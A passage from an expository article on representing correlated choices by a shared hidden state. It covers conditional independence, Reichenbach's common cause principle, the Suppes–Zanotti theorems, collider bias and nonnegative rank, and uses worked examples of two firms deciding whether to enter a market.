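# Representing correlated decisions by a shared hidden state: conditional independence across agents

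## What it means for choices to be independent given a shared hidden state

Two agents often make the same choice, or reliably opposite ones, although neither influences the other. An agent here is anything that makes a choice, such as a person, a firm or a program. For example, two cafés on different streets take in their outdoor chairs on the same afternoons, usually because of rain. A standard way to represent this pattern in probability theory is to assume a hidden state, a variable that the observer does not see and that several agents' choices depend on. The choices are then required to be conditionally independent given that state, which in this example means that someone who already knows it is raining learns nothing more about the second café by looking at the first.

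The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used conditional independence in the 1950s to connect correlation with causation. Statisticians later worked out its rules, and game theorists used it to describe what one player may believe about the others. Statisticians usually call the hidden state a latent variable, and physicists call it a hidden variable.

### Joint distributions and the hidden state

Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to enter a new market. The joint distribution of their choices gives the probability of each combination: both enter, only A enters, only B enters, or neither enters. Summing over B's choices gives the marginal distribution of A's choice, which is how likely A is to enter, ignoring what B does. The two choices are independent when every joint probability is the product of the marginal probabilities, P(a, b) = P(a) P(b). Equivalently, the probability of a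 given b, written P(a | b), equals P(a), so knowing B's choice does not change the probability of A's.

If entering is coded as 1 and staying out as 0, the covariance of the two choices measures their dependence and equals P(both enter) − P(A enters) P(B enters). Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. When each firm has only two options, the choices are independent exactly when their covariance is zero. With three or more options, dependent choices can also have zero covariance, so it is safer to check each pair of options separately.

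Conditional independence is the product condition applied within each value s of the state:

P(a, b | s) = P(a | s) P(b | s).

The University of Oxford's *Conditional Independence*, a chapter of lecture notes, lists several equivalent forms. One is P(a | b, s) = P(a | s), which is the café example in symbols. In another, the joint probability of a, b and s splits into one function of a and s and another function of b and s. Averaging the product condition over the values of the state gives the representation:

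P(a, b) = Σₛ P(s) P(a | s) P(b | s).

The right-hand side is a mixture, which is an average of distributions, one for each value of the state, weighted by P(s). Within each component the agents choose independently, so any overall dependence between their choices comes from the averaging. A third agent would add a factor P(c | s). No factor contains two agents' choices, so the formula rules out B reacting to A.

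Now let demand in the market be high or low, each with probability 1/2. Each firm enters with probability 0.9 if demand is high and 0.1 if it is low, and the firms' choices are independent given demand. Both enter with probability 0.81 under high demand and 0.01 under low demand, so the overall probability that both enter is 0.41.

| | B enters | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A enters | 0.41 | 0.09 |
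| A stays out | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Each firm enters half the time. If their choices were independent, both would enter with probability 0.25, and they would act alike half the time. Instead, both enter with probability 0.41, and they act alike with probability 0.82. The covariance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 and each choice has variance 0.25, so the correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

A's entry is evidence about B's choice only because it is evidence about demand. An observer who sees A enter raises the probability of high demand from 0.5 to 0.9, and so expects B to enter with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observer who already knows that demand is high gives B's entry a probability of 0.9 both before and after seeing A's choice. Philosophers say that demand screens off one choice from the other.

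### Where the covariance comes from

The 0.16 follows from a general rule. Let a(s) be the probability that A enters in state s, and b(s) the same for B. By the representation, the probability that both enter is the average of a(s)b(s) over the states, while the two marginal probabilities are the averages of a(s) and of b(s). Subtracting the product of the marginals gives

Cov(A, B) = E[a(S) b(S)] − E[a(S)] E[b(S)] = Cov(a(S), b(S)).

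When two agents' choices are independent given the hidden state, the covariance of the choices equals the covariance of their state-dependent choice probabilities. Without conditional independence, the covariance has a second term, the within-state covariance averaged over states.

If the state has two values and p is the probability of high demand, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference that demand makes to A's entry probability, times the difference it makes to B's. Here that is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. Hofer-Szabó derives this rule from the law of total probability in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*. For a state with more values, Mazzola (2017), in *Generalised Reichenbachian Common Cause Systems*, multiplies the probabilities of each pair of values by the differences in A's and B's entry probabilities between those values, then adds up the results for all pairs.

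Because the covariance is a product, it is zero if demand does not vary or if either firm ignores it. If high demand had probability 0.99, the covariance would shrink to about 0.006, even though the firms would be just as sensitive to demand as before. The same product covers firms that respond to demand in opposite ways. A discount chain that enters with probability 0.1 when demand is high and 0.9 when it is low has a covariance of −0.16 with firm A, and the two make opposite choices 82% of the time.

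Conditional independence also limits how weakly a state can be correlated with the choices it is supposed to explain. In the example, each firm's choice has a correlation of 0.8 with demand, and the correlation between the firms' choices is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With a two-valued state, the correlation between the choices is always such a product, so it cannot exceed either choice's correlation with the state. Hofer-Szabó recounts that Suppes and Zanotti proved the corresponding inequality for covariances in 1976 and took it as a reason to doubt conditional independence, which they found "too strong for a stochastic theory" that is not meant to be deterministic. The extreme case supports them, because two firms can always match only if the state completely determines their choices. If they always match, the probability that A enters and B does not must be zero in every state, and so must the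 probability that B enters and A does not. Within a state, each of these probabilities is a product of the firms' individual probabilities, so each firm must either enter for certain or stay out for certain.

### Rules for reasoning with conditional independence

With three or more agents, we often want to derive one independence from others without going back to the probabilities. Dawid (1979) showed in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory* that a few simple properties of conditional independence provide a framework for much of statistical inference. In *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) credit Dawid with four of these properties and call the set the semi-graphoid rules. The notation X ⊥ Y | Z means "X is independent of Y given Z", where each letter may stand for one choice, a group of choices or a state.

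- Symmetry: X ⊥ Y | Z implies Y ⊥ X | Z. If B's choice is uninformative about A's once one knows the state, A's is uninformative about B's.
- Decomposition: X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z implies X ⊥ Y | Z. If two facts together are irrelevant, each of them is irrelevant.
- Weak union: X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z implies X ⊥ W | (Y, Z). Learning one part of an irrelevant body of facts does not make the rest relevant.
- Contraction: X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Y, Z) together imply X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. If Y is irrelevant, and W is still irrelevant after one has learned Y, then the pair is irrelevant.

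A fifth rule, intersection, holds when every combination of values has positive probability. It says that if W is irrelevant to X once one knows Y, and Y is irrelevant to X once one knows W, then Y and W together are irrelevant to X. The rule can fail when some combinations have zero probability. Suppose firms A, B and C always follow the same consultant. Once one knows either B's or C's choice, the other adds nothing about A's, yet B's and C's choices together reveal exactly what A did.

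The four basic rules do not generate every valid inference. Researchers had conjectured that they did, but Studený refuted this. Pearl and colleagues thought it unlikely that any finite list of rules would be complete.

For three agents, the representation requires the full product P(a | s) P(b | s) P(c | s) in every state. Checking the agents two at a time is not enough, because X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z do not together imply X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z. Suppose firms A and B each decide whether to enter by privately tossing a fair coin, and firm C watches them and enters exactly when their choices match. Any two of the three choices are independent, but any two determine the third.

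### How conditioning can create dependence

Conditioning on an additional variable can make independent choices dependent. Suppose again that A and B decide by separate fair coins, with no shared state, and that a newspaper reports on every market that at least one of them enters. Three equally likely combinations remain among the reported markets, and B entered in two of them. The probability that B entered is therefore two thirds, but it falls to one half if A entered and rises to one if A stayed out. The two choices have a correlation of −1/2 in the reported markets.

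The newspaper story is a common effect of the two choices. Statisticians call such a variable a collider because the arrows from both causes point to it in a causal diagram. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables*, describe the association produced by conditioning on a collider as spurious. They note that it also arises from conditioning on something the collider influences, such as a reader's letter about the story.

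Researchers can unintentionally condition on a collider through how cases enter their data. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* cites Berkson's bias, in which hospital samples tend to show negative associations between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* likewise treats selection into a study as conditioning on a collider when the variables under study affect who is included.

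The distortion can also hide a real shared state. If we remove every market that neither firm entered from the earlier example of firms responding to demand, B entered 82% of the remaining markets that A entered and 100% of those that A avoided. The covariance is about −0.02 in the trimmed data, against 0.16 in the full set. An analyst working from a register of active markets would conclude that the firms mildly avoid each other. Any register that omits the markets neither firm entered gives a negative covariance as long as each firm sometimes enters alone, however strongly demand correlates their decisions.

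### Reichenbach's common cause

Demand in the two-firm example is a cause of both choices, as well as a device for factoring the table. Reichenbach made this causal reading precise in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. In his examples, if both lamps in a room go out at once, we look for a blown fuse, and if several actors in a company fall ill together, we suspect a shared meal.

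For two events A and B, Reichenbach required a common cause C to meet four conditions, with neither C nor its absence having probability zero:

1. P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) P(B | C)
2. P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) P(B | not C)
3. P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
4. P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

Under conditions 1 and 2, A and B are independent given that the cause is present and given that it is absent, so the cause screens them off from each other. Under conditions 3 and 4, each event is more likely when the cause is present. Together, the four conditions entail that A and B are positively correlated. This is the two-state covariance rule with both differences positive. Reichenbach's common cause principle goes in the other direction, from correlation to causes. If two events are positively correlated, then one causes the other, or they have an earlier common cause that satisfies the four conditions.

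The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to the example of the two lead actors. The food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if not. Each is then ill with probability 0.17, and both are ill with probability 0.073, where independence would give 0.0289. When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 0.88. The correlation is therefore evidence that the food is sometimes tainted, but it doesn't establish whether it was tainted on a particular night.

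The hidden-state representation is less restrictive than Reichenbach's conditions. It allows any number of states and negative correlations, and it does not require the state to be a cause. The difference matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns, some common causes fail the conditions and some things that satisfy them are not common causes. Finding a state that fits is weak evidence of a common cause in any case, since one can construct such a state for any joint distribution of choices.

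Nancy Cartwright's imaginary factory is the best-known case of a common cause that does not screen off its effects from each other. Whenever the factory runs, it produces a useful chemical with probability 0.8, and it releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Both therefore appear with probability 0.8, whereas screening off would require 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Cartwright argued that Reichenbach's conditions assume a cause that operates separately on each effect. A head office that draws lots once and sends the same order to two branches also violates this assumption, but including the result of the draw in the state makes the branches conditionally independent. Cartwright stipulated that the factory's process was irreducibly random, so there was no earlier draw to include. Clark Glymour replied that no one has found such a factory. This reply is fair if Reichenbach's principle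 is a generalisation about the actual world, but weaker if the principle is meant to be part of the concept of causation.

Elliott Sober's counterexample is closer to the data people have on agents. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain both rose for centuries, so high values of one accompany high values of the other, though they have no apparent common cause. Two firms that each open a few more branches every year, for unrelated reasons, would show the same pattern. The usual answer is that successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution, so an association in such a series is not a correlation in the sense Reichenbach's principle requires. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that excluding every such series could also exclude Reichenbach's own example, because an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow.

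### Whom the state is hidden from

Demand was hidden from an outside observer, and the probability of 1/2 described how often it was high. A state can also be a settled fact that only some people know. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, considers a three-player game in which everyone knows that players 1 and 2 went to business school, perhaps the same one, but "3 may not know what is taught there." Player 3 then thinks the other two are likely to act alike, even if they have never colluded or met, but cannot guess what they will do.

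The curriculum is the hidden state, and it is hidden only from player 3. Suppose player 3 thinks the school is equally likely to teach its students to enter new markets early or to wait, and that each graduate follows the teaching nine times in ten. Player 3's probabilities for the pair's choices then match the two-firm table, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation is zero for someone who has read the syllabus, so how correlated two agents' choices are can depend on what the person assigning the probabilities already knows.

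In Aumann's account, each player picks a definite action, since serious people seldom settle important decisions by tossing coins. The remaining uncertainty is about what the other players do not know. The 0.9 in the two-firm example can be read this way if each firm commissions its own survey of demand, the survey is right nine times in ten, and the firm enters whenever the survey is favourable. The survey result is a private signal, which is something one agent observes about the state and the others may not.

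In *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?*, Brandenburger (2006) turned the business-school remark into a formal condition. Given both signals, the probability of a pair of choices must be the product of two terms, one for each player, and each term may depend only on that player's own signal. If the signals are independent, the choices are too, so correlated choices that meet the condition must come from correlated signals. The two surveys are correlated signals, agreeing 82% of the time because both track demand. A single coin toss that both players watch is the limiting case, in which the two signals are identical.

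### Three sources of one correlation

A shared state has two rivals as an explanation of matching choices. One is influence, where an agent's choice depends on another agent's choice or on the decision problem the other faces, that is, on the other's options and circumstances. The remaining rival is selection of the cases observed, which works like the newspaper story. All three can produce the two-firm table to the last digit:

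- Influence: A decides by a fair coin, and B watches and does the same as A with probability 0.82.
- A shared state: both firms respond to demand, as in the original example.
- Selection: the firms toss separate fair coins, and an archive keeps every market where they matched but only 9 in 41 of those where they differed.

Data on the two choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because they imply the same joint distribution. They differ in what they predict under an intervention. If a regulator compels A to enter, B enters with probability 0.82 under influence. Under a shared state, B still enters half the time, because the order to A does not change demand. Under selection, B also enters half the time, counting all markets and not only the archived ones. The complete record of markets distinguishes a shared state from selection, because the correlation of 0.64 remains in that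 record if demand produces it but falls to zero if it comes from how markets were selected for the archive.

Real cases mix the three. If two firms respond to the same demand and also watch each other, conditioning on demand removes only part of the correlation. The remaining correlation does not by itself prove influence, since it could also come from an omitted second shared state, such as the price of credit.

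## Checking whether a hidden state exists, and what its existence shows

Copying, shared demand and a selective archive can all produce the two-firm table. In each case, some hidden state also makes the firms' choices conditionally independent, because such a state exists for any table of joint probabilities. Suppes and Zanotti (1981) proved this in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* for any finite number of agents with two options each. Claiming only that two agents share a hidden state therefore rules out very little, so most of the effort goes into finding further conditions that could turn out to be false.

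### A state that names the choices

The theorem says that two-valued choices have a state that makes them conditionally independent if and only if they have a joint distribution.

If such a hidden state exists, the agents' choices have a joint distribution. For any combination of choices, we can multiply the agents' individual probabilities within each value of the state, then average the products over the values to get the probability of that combination.

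For the other direction, start from the joint distribution and build the state:

1. List every combination of choices. With n agents and two options each, there are 2ⁿ of them.
2. Give the state one value for each combination, and give that value the combination's probability.
3. Let every agent do for certain what the combination says.

Given the state, each agent makes any particular choice with probability 0 or 1. The product of these probabilities is 1 for the combination of choices specified by the state and 0 for all others, as conditional independence requires. Averaging over the state returns the original joint distribution, which completes the proof.

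For the two firms, the construction gives a state with four values.

| State | Probability | P(A enters) | P(B enters) | P(both enter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "both enter" | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "only A enters" | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "only B enters" | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "neither enters" | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the last column is the product of the two before it. The construction also works for firms with three options or thirty, since it only needs a list of combinations.

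This state explains nothing, because it only restates what the firms did. Suppes and Zanotti acknowledged that its artificial character "severely limits its scientific interest", and valued the theorem mainly for clarifying the general framework. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, later pointed out that the same problem affects latent trait models, in which an unobserved ability or attitude accounts for correlated answers to a test or survey. If a researcher places no restrictions on the trait, a suitable one exists for any set of answers that has a joint distribution. Suppes thought the large literature on these models had generally failed to recognise this.

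A hidden state need not determine every choice, and Suppes and Zanotti ended with an example of one that doesn't. Suppose two firms' advertising budgets follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.64. A normally distributed state whose correlation with each budget is √0.64 = 0.8 makes the two conditionally independent. Knowing the state still leaves 36% of each budget's variance unexplained. If the budgets are negatively correlated, the state is positively correlated with one and negatively with the other.

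### When no state exists

A hidden state can fail to exist only when the choices have no joint distribution. Choices that someone records together always have one, given by the share of cases in which each combination occurred. To find a case where no hidden state exists, we therefore have to look at choices that nobody observes all at once.

Suppes and Zanotti's example has three two-valued variables, X, Y and Z, which we can read as the choices of three firms to enter a market or stay out. Each firm enters half the time. Entering counts as +1 and staying out as −1, so each choice has mean zero. Suppose every market is open to only two of the firms, so a researcher has one table for each pair, and the correlation in each table is −1/2. With this coding, the correlation is the probability that the two firms make the same choice minus the probability that they differ, so they differ three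 quarters of the time.

When three firms each choose between two options, at least two must choose the same one. At most two of the three pairs can differ, so in any joint distribution the three probabilities of differing add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 9/4, so no joint distribution fits all three tables. This means no single hidden state can account for all three tables together, although a hidden state can account for each table alone.

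Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the correlations of the three pairs, and m for the smallest of them. Suppes and Zanotti proved that three such choices with mean zero have a joint distribution, and hence a state, exactly when

−1 ≤ r₁ + r₂ + r₃ ≤ 1 + 2m.

In the example the sum is −3/2, which is below the lower bound of −1. It satisfies the upper bound, which is 1 + 2(−1/2) = 0. Other correlations violate the upper bound. If X and Y each have a correlation of 0.8 with Z but none with each other, the sum is 1.6 and the bound is 1. The upper bound implies, for example, that two firms that each match a third firm 90% of the time must match each other at least 80% of the time.

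With more agents, checking them three at a time is not enough. Suppes takes an example from Garg and Mermin in which five choices all have pairwise correlations of −1/3. The three correlations in each trio sum to exactly −1, so every trio passes. Five numbers that are each +1 or −1 add up to an odd number, whose square is at least 1. That square equals 5 plus twice the sum of the ten pairwise products, so the ten correlations must sum to at least −2. Here they sum to −10/3, so no shared hidden state can produce them.

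If the three firms' tables are accurate, a failure of this kind means that either a firm's choice depends on which rival it faces, or the markets available to one pair of firms differ from those available to another. Bell-type inequalities in physics are based on the same reasoning.

### Adding a common cause to a probability space

The state that names the choices can have many values, whereas Reichenbach required a single event that either occurs or doesn't and that makes both effects more likely. This stricter requirement is also easy to meet. A probability space is a collection of events with their probabilities. The one behind the two-firm table contains only events about entering and staying out, so it has no event called "high demand". *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* (Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó, 2008; first published in 1999) proves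 that any such space can be enlarged to include a common cause for every correlation in any finite set of positive correlations, without changing the original probabilities.

The method is to split each outcome into two copies, one in which the new event C occurs and one in which it does not, and to divide the outcome's probability between them. For the two firms, suppose C receives 98.8% of the probability that both enter, half of the probability that only one enters, and 1.2% of the probability that neither does. Then C has probability 1/2, and each firm enters with probability 0.9 when C occurs and 0.1 when it does not, the same numbers as for high demand. The firms' choices are independent whether or not C occurs.

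But the split uses no information about demand. An analyst could go through the records years later and mark markets at random, using the percentages above as the chances. The marks would screen off A's choice from B's just as well as demand does, although they could not have caused either choice. Other percentages would also work. One set marks 39% of markets. Both firms are certain to enter the marked markets, and each enters the others with probability 0.18.

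Hofer-Szabó and colleagues also noticed that Reichenbach's four conditions hold if C is the event that A enters. Once we know what A did, learning B's choice adds no information about it. They therefore required a "proper" common cause, which must differ from both effects by more than an event of probability zero. This requirement excludes A's own choice but not the analyst's marks.

Repeating the doubling covers several correlations by adding a separate common cause for each. A single two-valued cause cannot always cover them all, but a state with one value for every combination of choices can. Some classical probability spaces need no enlarging because they already contain a common cause for every correlated pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such spaces and reports that any classical space fits inside one. *A countable Boolean algebra that is Reichenbach's common cause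 complete* (2025) reports that even a countable collection of events can have this property.

Given these results, if someone presents correlated events with no common cause among the events listed, a defender of Reichenbach's principle can always reply that the cause is hidden. The encyclopedia concludes that the principle is not falsifiable when stated by the four conditions alone. It also warns against treating the extension theorems as proof of the principle. Whether they are even evidence for it depends on whether the enlarged space belongs to a theory with independent support.

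### Restrictions that give the claim content

A claim about a shared state is informative only if some possible observation would contradict it. There are several ways to make such a claim testable, and they differ in how much they rule out.

One approach is to limit the number of values the hidden state can take. If two firms choose among three regions, use all three and always pick the same one, the state needs at least three values, so a two-valued state cannot explain their choices. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) equates the smallest sufficient number of values with the nonnegative rank of the table of joint probabilities, and notes that merging values of the state generally stops it from screening off the correlation. With two firms and two options, the limit rules out a correlation only if it allows a single value, because a state that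 records one firm's choice has just two values and always screens off the correlation.

A limit can also be too strict. In an earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Arntzenius describes two unrelated commuters, Harry and Johnny, who both tend to skip the 8 a.m. train if it is full or has no dining car. Someone who knows only that the train is full should still expect their choices to be correlated, because both also respond to the dining car. The natural hidden state here has four values, since it records both whether the train is full and whether it has a dining car.

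We can instead require every agent to respond to the state in the same way. By the covariance rule, the covariance of two agents' choices is then the variance of their shared choice probability, which cannot be negative. The discount chain that avoids the markets firm A enters has choices negatively correlated with A's, so it cannot share A's rule, whatever the state is. Suppes reports a theorem he and Zanotti published in 1980, which shows that if two choices are exchangeable, a state with a common response rule exists exactly when their correlation is zero or positive. Abner Shimony objected that requiring so much symmetry is too strong in physics. For agents, the requirement is natural for two branches of one chain but implausible for a chain and its discount rival. For large groups of exchangeable agents, it leads to de Finetti's theorem.

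A weaker condition lets the rules differ but requires the state to be a single number, such as the level of demand, and requires that each agent's probability of entering never falls as that number increases. Holland and Rosenbaum (1985) showed in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models IRT* that all such models imply a strong form of positive dependence, which they called conditional association. Agents' choices must not be negatively associated, either overall or within any group of cases selected by other agents' choices.

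Selecting cases by agent C's choice changes how likely each value of the state is, but not how agents A and B respond to the state. A's and B's choices also remain independent given the state. Within the selected cases, the covariance of their choices therefore equals the covariance of their expected choices given the state. Both expected choices rise with the state, so this covariance cannot be negative.

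This condition can fail even when no pair of agents is negatively correlated. Suppose A and B each decide by a separate fair coin flip, and C watches them and enters if at least one of them does. A and B are uncorrelated, and each is positively correlated with C. But among the markets that C enters, A and B have a correlation of −1/2, as in the newspaper example. No one-dimensional state with rising choice probabilities can produce this pattern, so under this restriction, data on choices alone can be evidence against a shared state. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because some tables produced by influence also pass, including the one in which B copies A 82% of the time. Ellis and Junker later studied infinite sequences of choices. They proved that a useful state of this kind exists if and only if the choices satisfy conditional association and a second condition, roughly that dependence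 between choices fades as one conditions on more of the others.

When agents face different decision problems on different occasions, we can also require that the distribution of the state not depend on those problems. Without this requirement, we could construct a new state for each combination of problems that specifies the agents' choices, and no data could rule it out. If we impose the requirement and each agent responds only to the state and its own problem, the same distribution must account for the choices in every combination, as in the example of the three firms.

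The remaining restriction is to identify the state with something real that existed before the choices, because later events can screen off too. Once we know what a trade register lists for both firms, learning one firm's decision gives no further information about the other's, but the register comes too late to explain the decisions. Arntzenius generalises the point to deterministic systems, where any correlated events are screened off by some later condition, usually a scattered and unnatural one. Counting any condition as a common cause, however scattered, would make the common cause principle trivial in such a world. Arntzenius thinks it would also hide the remarkable fact that when natural, localised quantities are correlated and neither causes the other, we can almost always find a fairly natural earlier cause that screens them off.

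This restriction is the most demanding because testing it requires data on the state as well as on the choices. If the two firms' shared state is the demand shown in last quarter's sales figures, anyone with the figures can check whether the correlation of 0.64 disappears within each level of demand.

### Counterexamples to Reichenbach's principle

Once the common cause has to be real and earlier, the principle can fail, and philosophers have proposed many cases where it seems to. Elliott Sober's bread prices and sea levels have produced the longest debate. Sober's invented data cover eight years:

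| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
| Venetian sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |

Both series are above their averages in years 5 to 8 and below them before that. The price is above average with probability 1/2, and so is the sea level. Both are above average together with probability 1/2, whereas independence would give 1/4.

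Kevin Hoover gave the usual answer, that series without a stable distribution are associated but not correlated. Daniel Steel accepted the dependence as genuine and explained it by the mixing of data from different periods. If bread prices and sea levels are independent within an early period and within a later one, but both are higher in the later period, the pooled data show a dependence. Arntzenius proposed restating the principle in terms of the chances of moving from one year's values to the next. Given last year's bread price, this year's price is independent of the sea level, so the restated principle holds. The correlation also depends on how the events are described. Hofer-Szabó points out that it vanishes if we record only whether each quantity rose during the year, because both rose every year.

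San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, applied the extension theorem to Sober's table. The event "this is a later-than-average year" screens off the two series perfectly, since both are certain to be high when it occurs and low when it does not. San Pedro admitted to not knowing how a late year could be a cause, and suggested that the correlation may be purely formal and so need no causal explanation. But this reply works only if we can recognise purely formal correlations without relying on our failure to find a cause.

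Sober was not persuaded by such defences. In *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), he argued that one of them suggests a weaker principle that avoids the example, but that evolutionary biology shows this principle is also mistaken. In *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause* (2007), Reiss found problems both with attempts to defuse the example and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences, and proposed another version of the principle.

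Other counterexamples rely on chance. If a 2 kg brick falls and breaks in two at a point that nothing determines in advance, one piece weighs 1.2 kg exactly when the other weighs 0.8 kg, and no earlier event screens off one weight from the other. Mazzola answers that a common cause has to explain only the difference between the correlation we observe and the one we had reason to expect. Conservation of mass already leads us to expect the weights to be correlated, so their correlation needs no common cause. The same reasoning applies to two departments that divide a fixed budget, because their spending must be negatively correlated whatever else they share.

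Arntzenius's example of a flock of birds is closer to the behaviour of agents. If every bird follows a leader, the leader is an ordinary common cause. But each bird may instead react to nearby predators and insects while staying close to its neighbours. The birds' movements are then correlated, although no single local event causes the correlation. A complete description of the flock and its surroundings a moment earlier might screen off the movements from one another, but it would be nearly as unwieldy as a state that lists them all. Arntzenius says that in practice we treat such a flock as one unit and do not ask for a common cause. For anyone studying the birds as separate agents, the flock is a case of mutual influence, which a shared-state representation would misdescribe.

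Quantum physics provides the most serious challenge to Reichenbach's principle. Measurements on two distant particles give correlated results, even when neither could influence the other without a signal faster than light. Under assumptions that Arntzenius considers extremely plausible, no earlier state screens off the results from each other. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues replied that the usual argument assumes one common cause for all the pairs of measurement directions, while the principle requires only some cause for each pair. Arntzenius found it hard to see how these separate causes could exist without combining into a single state that covers every pair. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026) proposes that the correlations come from selection bias. They would then resemble the archive of mostly matching markets and would not be an exception to the principle.

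Arntzenius concludes that the principle is approximate, and explains why it works as often as it does. It holds when the factors affecting each outcome, other than the common cause, are independent of those affecting the others. Whether two actors who eat the same bad food fall ill depends partly on their own bodies, and what happens in one body is normally unrelated to what happens in the other. Similarly, for the two firms, given the level of demand, the other influences on A's decision, such as an error in its own survey, must be independent of the other influences on B's. If both firms buy their surveys from the same agency, their errors may be correlated, and then demand alone will not screen off one choice from the other.

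## Choosing the state: how many values, how much information, and whether data can fix it

Many hidden states can fit the same choices. In the two-firm table, demand fits, and so does a state that records both firms' choices. An analyst who has no direct record of the state must choose among the states that fit, and can prefer the one with the fewest values or the one that carries the least information about the choices. Both rules favor simplicity, and neither shows that the chosen state is real. Data on a third agent are more useful because they can rule out states that fit the first two agents equally well.

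### The fewest values that work

In the mixture formula, the table of joint probabilities is a sum of tables, one for each value of the state. Each entry in one of these tables is a number for A's option times a number for B's option. For the two firms, the joint table splits by demand as follows.

| | High demand | Low demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both enter | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| Only A enters | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
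| Only B enters | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Neither enters | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.41 |

The nonnegative rank of a table is the smallest number of such patterns, with no negative entries, that add up to it. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, show how to turn any such sum into a hidden state and back. The entries of each pattern add up to the probability of one value of the state, and dividing the pattern by that total gives the probabilities of the agents' choices given that value. The nonnegative rank is therefore the smallest number of values a state can have and still screen off one agent's choice from the other's.

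A table has nonnegative rank 1 exactly when the choices are independent. If the choices are dependent and each has two options, the nonnegative rank is always 2, because a state that records A's choice makes the choices conditionally independent. For the same reason, the rank never exceeds the smaller number of options. If A has three options and B has thirty, a state with three values is enough.

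Ordinary matrix rank, which allows negative numbers in the patterns, is a lower bound on the nonnegative rank and is quick to compute. If the ordinary rank is 2, the nonnegative rank is also 2, however many options the agents have. If the ordinary rank is higher than 2, the two ranks can differ. Suppose a coffee van parks at one of the four corners of a square, and an ice-cream van parks along one of the two sides that meet there, with all eight combinations equally likely. This table has ordinary rank 3 but nonnegative rank 4, so the state needs four values.

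We can see why by numbering the corners and sides so that corner 1 touches sides 1 and 2, corner 2 touches sides 2 and 3, and so on round the square. In four combinations the corner and the side have the same number, and each of these needs its own value of the state. If one value allowed both corner 1 with side 1 and corner 2 with side 2, independence within that value would also allow corner 2 with side 1, which never happens. Every other pair of these combinations leads to the same problem. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) traces the example to 1974.

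The gap between the ordinary rank and the number of values the state needs can also grow without limit. If two firms each choose one of m sites along a road, and the probability of each pair of sites is proportional to the squared distance between them, the ordinary rank never exceeds 3, while the number of values the state needs grows roughly as the logarithm of m.

Computing the nonnegative rank is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm handles tables of every size unless P = NP. For a fixed r, an algorithm can check whether r values are enough for an m-by-k table in time of order (mk) to the power r². This is efficient only in theory, because for a four-by-four table and three values the expression is already 16⁹, or about 69 billion. *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes even that case as impractical with the solvers of the time. But when the ordinary rank is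 at most 3, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the nonnegative rank equals it, according to *Matrices of nonnegative integer rank two* (2026).

Finding the smallest state is hard partly because it may need irrational probabilities even when every entry in the table is a fraction. Shitov proved in *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) that finding the nonnegative rank is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

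A table estimated from data usually has full rank because of sampling error, so fitting it exactly would require as many hidden-state values as the agent with fewer options has options. In practice, analysts look for the smallest number of values that fits the table approximately.

### How much the state has to reveal

The number of values a state has can be a poor guide to how much coordination it provides. Suppose two firms always open in the same region, chosen from thirty, and they choose each region half as often as the one before it. The state needs thirty values, but the first few cover almost every case.

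Information theory measures this difference in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The entropy of a variable, −Σ p log₂ p, is the average uncertainty about its value. It is just under 2 bits for these regions and would be 4.9 bits for thirty equally popular regions. The mutual information of two variables is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average.

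In the two-firm example, A's choice has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who learns B's choice still gives probability 0.18 to A having done the opposite. The entropy of an event with probability x is h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), so the remaining uncertainty about A's choice is h(0.18) = 0.68 bits. The mutual information between the choices is therefore 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits.

It might seem that a state carrying 0.32 bits could account for this dependence, but it needs more. In 1975, Aaron Wyner defined the common information of two variables as the least information a state can carry about the pair if it makes them conditionally independent:

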